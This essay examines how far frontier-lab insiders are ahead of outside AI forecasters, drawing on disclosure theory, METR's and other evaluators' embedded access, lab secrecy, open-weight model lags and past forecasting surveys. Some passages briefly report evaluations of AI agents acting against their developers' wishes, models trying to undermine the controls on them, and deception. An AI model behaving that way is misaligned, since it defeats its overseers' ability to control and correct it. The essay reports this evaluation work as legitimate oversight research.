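The share of successes that labs announce depends on the milestone. A proof of a famous conjecture brings prestige and is hard to keep quiet. By OpenAI's account, the company published its Navier–Stokes proof three days after obtaining it. After a few weeks without an announcement, a forecaster can be fairly sure that no lab has a proof it considers finished. Publishing a new training method brings little prestige and helps every rival, so silence is almost no evidence that labs haven't found one. The share also grows with time. If a lab always announces its successes after six months of checking and safety work, outsiders can't use its silence before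 then to distinguish it from a failing lab.

### What to infer from a benchmark score

A score on a public benchmark is close to the kind of checkable claim that Grossman and Milgrom had in mind, provided that others can test the model. It sets a lower bound on what the lab can do, since the lab may have something better in-house. A missing score can also be informative. If every rival reports a standard test and one lab leaves it out, its result was probably poor. Outsiders can assume that the lab ran the test, since doing so costs little, and that publishing the score would have revealed little to competitors.

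Labs choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above their true level. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the top variant's lead is genuine, but a forecaster who doesn't know how many variants a lab tried can't tell how much.

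Scores for unreleased models are harder to use because outsiders can't rerun the test. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic kept a model called Mythos private but published its evaluation results one month after starting to use it internally. Forecasters learn much more from such results than they would if the lab published nothing, but they have to trust the lab's testing until it releases the model or lets an outside evaluator test it.

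### What to infer from a bare prediction

When the head of a lab says a milestone is two years away, nobody can check the claim until the two years are up. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements.

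Suppose outsiders think a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years. A chief executive knows the exact date but wants outsiders to expect it a year earlier, perhaps to help raise money. If outsiders believed whatever date they heard, the executive would subtract a year. Outsiders would learn to add it back, and the executive would then subtract two. Because each side would keep adjusting to the other, outsiders could not trust any exact date the executive gave.

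A vaguer statement can be honest. Suppose the executive wants outsiders to expect the milestone one year earlier than its true date, which could be anywhere in the next ten years. The executive says "soon" for anything within seven years and "not soon" for anything later. Outsiders who hear "soon" expect the milestone in 3.5 years, and those who hear "not soon" expect it in 8.5. An executive who knows that the true figure is seven years wants outsiders to believe six, which is equally far from both, so neither answer is better. With a shorter true figure the executive prefers to say "soon", and with a longer one "not soon", so both statements are honest. No finer set of honest statements is possible in this example, so outsiders learn no more from "2028" than from "soon".

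A larger bias makes the statement even vaguer. If the executive wants outsiders to be wrong by two years, "soon" covers everything up to nine years. Once the bias reaches two and a half years, outsiders learn nothing from the statement.

The model assumes that the executive knows the date and that outsiders know the bias, and neither is true of AI. Even the direction of the bias is unclear, because a company may want investors to expect powerful AI early and legislators to expect it late. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that when a speaker has opposing incentives to mislead two audiences, a public statement to both can sometimes be credible even though a private one to either would not be. That is one reason to give more weight to a leader's public statements than to their private statements to investors. A leader who makes many predictions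 with dates also builds a record that others can score.

### When rivals know each other's progress

What a lab reveals can also change how fast its rivals work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In the model, the danger of a disaster rises as the teams know more, because discovering a close rival gives a team a new reason to take fewer precautions.

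In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that a race becomes more dangerous when rivals learn that they are close, but safer when they learn that one of them is so far ahead or behind that cutting corners would make little difference.

News of a lab's progress can bring a milestone closer, as the rumour about the Millennium problems apparently did at OpenAI. A lab with a narrow lead therefore has a strong reason to hide it. Buck and Anders also expect more secrecy from labs with a wide lead. They argue that a company would feel less pressure to release its models if its AI systems were speeding up its own research and it was confident of being well ahead. Outsiders would then see least of the leading lab's work when its progress was fastest.

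### Research papers and California's disclosure law

Labs have become more careful about publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and stricter internal vetting. DeepMind said that its researchers would still be able to publish. Under an embargo like this, forecasters who read a paper on a new training method learn what the lab knew at least six months earlier. They can infer very little from the absence of a paper, because the lab may have made a discovery and embargoed it.

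California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. As Buck and Anders note, developers must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. The law lets a company propose a different reasonable schedule. Companies can black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, and the reports on internal models are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may therefore learn that a lab has a dangerous unreleased model, but forecasters won't learn it from the filing.

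The law may do more to make companies' public statements credible. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, but the risk of a lawsuit gives it some reason to be accurate. The prohibition doesn't cover an executive's guess about when AI will reach human level.

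### METR's access to Anthropic

A company can also make its private knowledge credible by showing it to an outsider who can vouch for it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now had "employee-like access" at the company. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, citing computing power and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. Evaluators would see such material and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

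METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since August, trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work that drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

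No outsider could have produced that estimate from public data, and it affects forecast dates. Suppose a milestone was 24 months away at Anthropic's old pace. It would be 12 months away at twice that pace, about 18 months at 1.3 times, and eight months at three times. Forecasters should be more cautious about applying the figure to other labs. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the speed-up was 1.4 times, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

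The assessment also shows how much an accurate public statement can leave out. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A reader who knew only that the number was below 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5, and would have put the milestone in the example 16 months away instead of 12.

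METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Insiders' impressions of their own productivity would have been a poor substitute for this work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run.

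Much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is Verrecchia's cost of disclosure. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outside forecaster would most want to see. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

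A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify.

Forecasters therefore have to judge how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic and published criticisms of the company. But it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also relied on records and interviews, and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Its estimate still deserves much more weight than an equally uncheckable figure from Anthropic, because METR gains nothing from making the company look fast or slow.

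METR also has private knowledge of several labs, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the three-lab example, one person with that access would know the answer to the question that no insider could settle. But METR was assessing the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, not forecasting milestones, and it has to keep each company's secrets. Its own rules limit information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, so perhaps nobody at METR knows everything the four companies shared.

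### The assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators of AI models often used to see only the final version, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. They could therefore give forecasters little advance warning. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

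Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents them from publishing any results about such models, which matter most for forecasting.

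Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

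In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She argued that evaluators need those conversations to find out what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

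The terms about missing evidence may be the most useful for forecasting capabilities. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved or declined each request. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. These rights remove the difficulty that Dye described, because outsiders know that the evidence exists and that the company chose to withhold it. The difficulty that Verrecchia described remains, because a company can cite confidentiality to withhold either a valuable training method or an embarrassing result, and only the evaluator knows which it is.

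Later in November, OpenAI also released data without involving an evaluator. The data showed how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Forecasters can use such data to extrapolate progress, but frontier labs rarely release it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also learn by talking to lab staff, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made those conversations riskier. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

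The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information changed hands and what the researchers had permission to share. But either version gives remaining staff a reason to be more careful. If OpenAI is right, employees now know that it investigates and punishes mishandling of sensitive information, and if the researchers are right, people can lose their jobs even for contact with an approved evaluator. Forecasters should therefore expect to hear less from OpenAI staff through informal channels, and should draw weaker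 conclusions from an absence of rumours.

### Findings that are risky to publish

Companies may hide results for security reasons as well as for commercial advantage. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

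Forecasters now know that both companies have made discoveries in cryptography that they consider too sensitive to share. They don't know which systems the weaknesses affect, how serious they are, or how much of the work the models did without human help. Competition often brings out commercial secrets, but it may not bring out these details, because neither company can win prestige by publishing first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, warned in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Until others make the same discoveries, the public record will be least complete where the results are strongest, and forecasters who extrapolate from published attacks will expect the next serious one too late.

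## How many months ahead insiders are

Buck Shlegeris, who drafted his and Anders's essay, estimates the insider's advantage by comparing a crystal ball with a job at a frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The crystal ball would show him everything he will know about AI *n* months from now, and the job would give him access to private information. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if *n* were 2.5.

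### What the 2.5 months measures

The crystal ball covers every company, but an employee mostly sees one, so staff may learn their own lab's results much more than 2.5 months early. If three labs produce equally useful news, and that news is worth more in proportion to how early it arrives, then seeing one lab's news 7.5 months early is worth as much as seeing all three labs' news 2.5 months early. The real lead on a lab's own results is probably shorter than 7.5 months, because staff also hear rumours about rivals and learn some things that never become public. But an OpenAI employee could easily be six months ahead on OpenAI's work and know no more about Anthropic's than a well-informed outsider.

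Shlegeris also measures usefulness by what would help "for making AI go well", which differs from what would help predict when a milestone will be reached. He gives most weight to knowledge of safety work, followed by knowledge of what unreleased models can do, and then knowledge of algorithms and model designs. On safety, staff know much more than outsiders about how companies train their models to behave, what goes wrong, and how they fix it. For example, companies publish very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values.

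Someone forecasting milestones would reverse much of that order. Unreleased capabilities would matter most, then training methods, and the details of character training would hardly matter. The figure for forecasting could therefore be higher or lower than 2.5 months, and nobody has estimated it separately.

Shlegeris, the outsider in this comparison, is also unusually well informed. He talks to lab researchers all the time, and some of them occasionally tell him what seem to be important company secrets. Someone who relies on newspapers and published papers is further behind the insiders than he is.

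The figure is one person's judgement, and he says he isn't very sure of it. He reports that the lab staff he has asked gave a similar median, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and they are presumably people he knows. He would like someone to do a proper survey. Some of the staff told him that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend, while others said it had made little difference.

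Even so, a lead of a few months is plausible, and inside knowledge of that kind should matter most for questions that close soon. An insider with a 2.5-month lead may already know the answer to a question that closes in ten weeks, but the same lead covers only a small part of the forecast period for a question that closes in 2035.

### Four cases with dates

Some of the best-known cases have gaps much longer than 2.5 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Buck and Anders also give about seven months. For o1, they count from November 2023, when OpenAI's reasoning project already existed under the name Q*, to the first release in September 2024.

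| Case | When insiders had it | When outsiders had it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 8 August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023, release | About 7 months |
| Reasoning work behind o1 | November 2023 or earlier | 12 September 2024, release of o1-preview | About 10 months or more |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Unknown date before publication, at Anthropic and OpenAI | 2022, DeepMind's paper | Unknown |
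| Claude Mythos, test results | Start of internal use | Publication of the results | About 1 month |
| Claude Mythos, a model to use | Mid-February 2026, assumed end of training | Early June 2026, release of Claude Fable | About 4 months |

Some of these dates and claims have less support than others. Buck and Anders are the only source here for the start of the o1 gap, the claim that rivals already knew the Chinchilla laws, and the one-month gap for Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues assume the mid-February date for the sake of argument, and Anthropic did not announce it.

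The lag also isn't quite the same thing in each case. Outsiders knew little about GPT-4 before its release. The press reported on Q* long before o1 came out, so outsiders knew that OpenAI was working on something but not how well it worked. They had Mythos's scores after about a month but waited much longer for a model they could test themselves. The same thing had happened with o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, which was announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, according to records from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For a forecaster who only needs to know whether a model has reached a certain score, the lag ends with the announcement.

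Shlegeris picked GPT-4 and o1 as big examples, and they are famous partly because they were such large advances, so they are a poor guide to the average release. They do suggest that insiders' lead can be longest for the most important advances.

Chinchilla differs from the others because staff at several labs knew about it at the same time. A forecaster could have learned the secret from any of the three companies and would have gained nothing by hearing it from the other two. Shlegeris thinks that little private information is known at several labs like this, and that an employee's advantage therefore depends heavily on which company they work for.

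Having a model early doesn't guarantee that its makers understand what they have. Buck and Anders say that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees knew their own models well but did not know what a Chinese competitor could do.

### What open-weight models reveal

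Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give indirect evidence of how long an advance stays exclusive. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, at least one other developer has found a way to reach the same capability.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

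The lag in months depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Because each model's score is uncertain, Epoch AI simulates many possible values. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

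Estimates of the lag vary so much because they are sensitive to small errors in a model's score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That put it above GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was more than eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. The two closed models' scores are only 3.5 points apart, so a small error in Kimi's score could change its estimated lag by three months.

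Open-weight models are roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, compared with four to six months on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, or training on some of the questions by accident. Hosting could also explain part of the difference. People who run private benchmarks often use an independent hosting company to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

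Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each era roughly halves from one era to the next. For reasoning models it took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6 to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But the average lag in Epoch AI's estimates rose from three months to four, and on both public and private benchmarks the lag seems to have grown since the original R1 came out in January 2025.

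These findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight developers take to reach a fixed target, while Epoch AI measures how far they are behind the leading labs, which keep advancing. Open-weight developers can reach each target sooner and still fall further behind if the leading labs also move faster. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the first era.

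The open-weight lag can err in either direction as a measure of insiders' lead. It may overstate how long a method stays secret, because a rival can know the method but lack the chips to use it. It may also understate this, because distillation lets a developer reproduce some of a stronger model's capability without learning how the original lab achieved it. Buck and Anders believe that open-weight models probably involved substantial distillation, so their developers are further behind in algorithms than in scores. This matters for forecasting who will make the next advance, because a company that has copied a capability may not be able to develop the next one itself.

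The open-weight lag also counts only the time after a closed model becomes public. OpenAI's reasoning work existed by November 2023, and DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, about fourteen months later, on 20 January 2025. Only the last four of those months came after OpenAI released o1-preview, so an outsider who used the lag to estimate how long OpenAI had kept its advantage would have missed the first ten.

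### How rivals reproduced reasoning models

If rivals needed only a few months to build reasoning models after OpenAI released o1, why didn't they build them earlier? OpenAI never published a full account of how it trained o1.

Much of the general idea was already public. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on process rewards, which train a model by grading each step of a solution, not just the final answer. OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that work through possible moves before acting. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

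Rivals lacked evidence that the approach would work. A lab has many promising ideas and a limited number of chips, and before September 2024 a competitor could not tell whether Q* was a breakthrough or just another rumoured project. The release of o1-preview largely settled that question. Rivals could run it on their own problems, see where it improved on older models, and decide that the idea deserved a large share of their computing budget. They could also use it to rule out some explanations of how it worked. A team that knows a method exists has reason to keep looking after its first few versions fail, when it might otherwise give up.

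DeepSeek then described its own training method when it released R1. The method relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check. Other developers no longer had to infer a method from OpenAI's product.

This account relies partly on second-hand reports of what people at the companies believed, but it fits the dates. Months of rumours about Q* had not produced a public competitor, but a working product quickly did. This suggests that forecasters should expect other labs to follow soon after a release. An insider who knows that a successful method is about to become public can therefore also predict that several rivals will probably have a version within the year.

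### Will the lead shrink or grow?

Competition is the main reason to expect a shorter lead. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model as long as it held back GPT-4. The two leading companies also release a new model every 51 days, which gives outsiders frequent chances to correct their estimates.

Insiders' lead could grow again if a lab that was well ahead used AI to speed up its own research and felt less pressure to release its models. Fewer human researchers would also need to know what the lab was doing, so fewer people could leak it. Buck and Anders think gossip might then stop.

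A lab would still find it hard to stay completely silent. It needs investors, who want to see products and revenue, and its data centres are large enough to show up in satellite pictures. But outsiders can't tell from a picture whether the chips are running models for customers or training the next one. A lab could also fund its research by selling older models, or applications that reveal little about the model underneath, while keeping its newest model to itself.

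Even if insiders' lead stays the same number of months, outsiders may fall further behind in capability as progress speeds up. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a 2.5-month lead covers as much progress as five months used to. Shlegeris warns against treating his figure as a constant measure.

Events since Buck and Anders wrote suggest a longer lead, at least for capabilities. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof stayed internal for weeks after the proof appeared, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was deliberately holding models back.

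### Anthropic's pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development needs to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He announces several measures that affect insiders and outsiders differently.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause lengthens insiders' lead because staff can still learn what the models do while the public waits for the classifiers to meet the company's own standard. If Anthropic publishes test results in the meantime, as it did with Mythos, outsiders will mainly lack practical experience with the models, but otherwise they won't know the scores either.

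Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued, which widened the gap between staff who could use the model and those who couldn't. An engineer who spoke to a forecaster during that period may have had little more experience with the model than an outsider.

Another measure delayed the next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay doesn't lengthen insiders' lead, because nobody can know the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but staff had private knowledge of the schedule until the announcement.

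The news coverage shows how easily outsiders can get such a schedule wrong. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's public release. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to a release, although the article explains that the company had pushed back training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the original passage, which concerns pretraining. Someone who read only the headlines might have expected the new model in January, but the company planned only to start training it then.

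In the same passage, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His range for China is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and closer to the results on private benchmarks. He may be counting models that his company hasn't released. He also supports a slower pace and limits on chip exports to China, so his estimate is useful but not neutral.

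A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from the essay. If that were true, forecasters would have had much weaker evidence from the announcement about when the next model would arrive than it seemed.

Anthropic's last measure is a waiting period, which it calls an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable (commitment quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The waiting period affects forecasts by slowing the research. It leaves outsiders no better informed,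 because Anthropic doesn't have to publish anything during the two weeks.

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, makes a simple estimate of that effect. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

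*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the same group, estimates the effect on earlier milestones. If Anthropic's 14-day rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement.

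These figures come from one speculative model, and their distributions are wide, but they help show how much knowledge of a lab's schedule should change a forecast. An Anthropic employee who knew about the pretraining delay before 30 November could have moved a forecast for the company's next major model by six weeks or more, while the same knowledge would have justified moving a forecast of when AI first automates AI research anywhere by a few days.

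## Surveys and tournaments compared with what happened

Researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress since 2016, and enough deadlines have passed to check many of them. Most of the forecasters had no access to any lab's unpublished results, which may explain some of their mistakes. One test is whether a lab already had the model that settled a question when the forecasters answered. If so, an insider could have done better. If nobody had trained it yet, insiders lacked the deciding result too, and the mistake needs another explanation.

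### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted AI's scores on two difficult benchmarks a year ahead. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from competitions for the best American high-school students. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence compared the predictions with the results. The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it rose to 68%. The best model had scored about 7% on MATH when the benchmark came out. The superforecasters expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

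Knowing the field didn't help forecasters predict MATH scores. Steinhardt's forecast was lower than the superforecasters', and he had the impression that most of his colleagues expected even less. The published trend was misleading too. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, and that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Staff at a frontier lab might have known which algorithms their colleagues were trying, but they probably couldn't have seen the result in advance, because the contest asked about scores a year away and even GPT-4 stayed secret for only about seven months after its training ended.

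The following year was a better test of how secrecy affects forecasts. In mid-2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. GPT-4 was still secret then and came out before his deadline, but his forecasts held up. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle. Results can also land there when a forecast is very vague, and these are only two questions answered by one person. Still, his forecasts were much better than the year before, and nothing suggests that he knew about GPT-4.

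### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do tasks ranging from playing particular games to proving theorems.

According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated. Games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming advanced faster. The 2022 respondents did worse. A few months before ChatGPT came out, they expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached such milestones within months.

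Secrecy probably mattered here. GPT-4 was in training or just finished when the 2022 respondents answered, so some OpenAI staff could have tried these tasks on an early version. But the secret was only a few months old, and the respondents' forecasts were off by years. They could have given these tasks earlier dates without knowing about GPT-4, if they had allowed for a better model than the ones they had used.

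Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers in the next survey, in October 2023, put the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The sample also changed, since AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 and two in 2022. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the wording while keeping the definition the same can shift such estimates by ten to 15 years. So nobody can say how much of the 13-year shift was a response to the new models.

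The researchers' worst miss was in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists their 2023 estimates as 22 years until AI could prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years, or around 2050, until it could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), says the median for the second milestone had moved to about 2054 by December 2024. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after that December.

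The move from 2050 to 2054 may only reflect how the answers were analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, and the shape of the curve strongly affects the results for distant milestones. But these choices are very unlikely to account for an error of 28 years.

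Secrecy can't explain much of it either. OpenAI didn't start training the model that produced the proof until August 2026. In December 2024, the most relevant private knowledge was probably how good o3 was at math, and OpenAI announced o3 that month. Someone who saw o3's results early would have had good reason to choose a date before 2054, but would still have had to guess how far the improvement would continue.

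AI Impacts published the 2024 survey results in 2026, more than a year after the respondents answered. That delay is several times longer than the two and a half months by which Shlegeris thinks insiders are ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions that have resolved. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

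| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four results all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

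Private knowledge could have helped with some of these questions. GPT-4 finished training in the year of the tournament and later scored 86.4% on MMLU, so an OpenAI employee might have known that the other participants' forecasts were too low. On the Olympiad question, however, insiders would have had to forecast three years of progress like everyone else, because no lab had a model in 2022 that could win gold.

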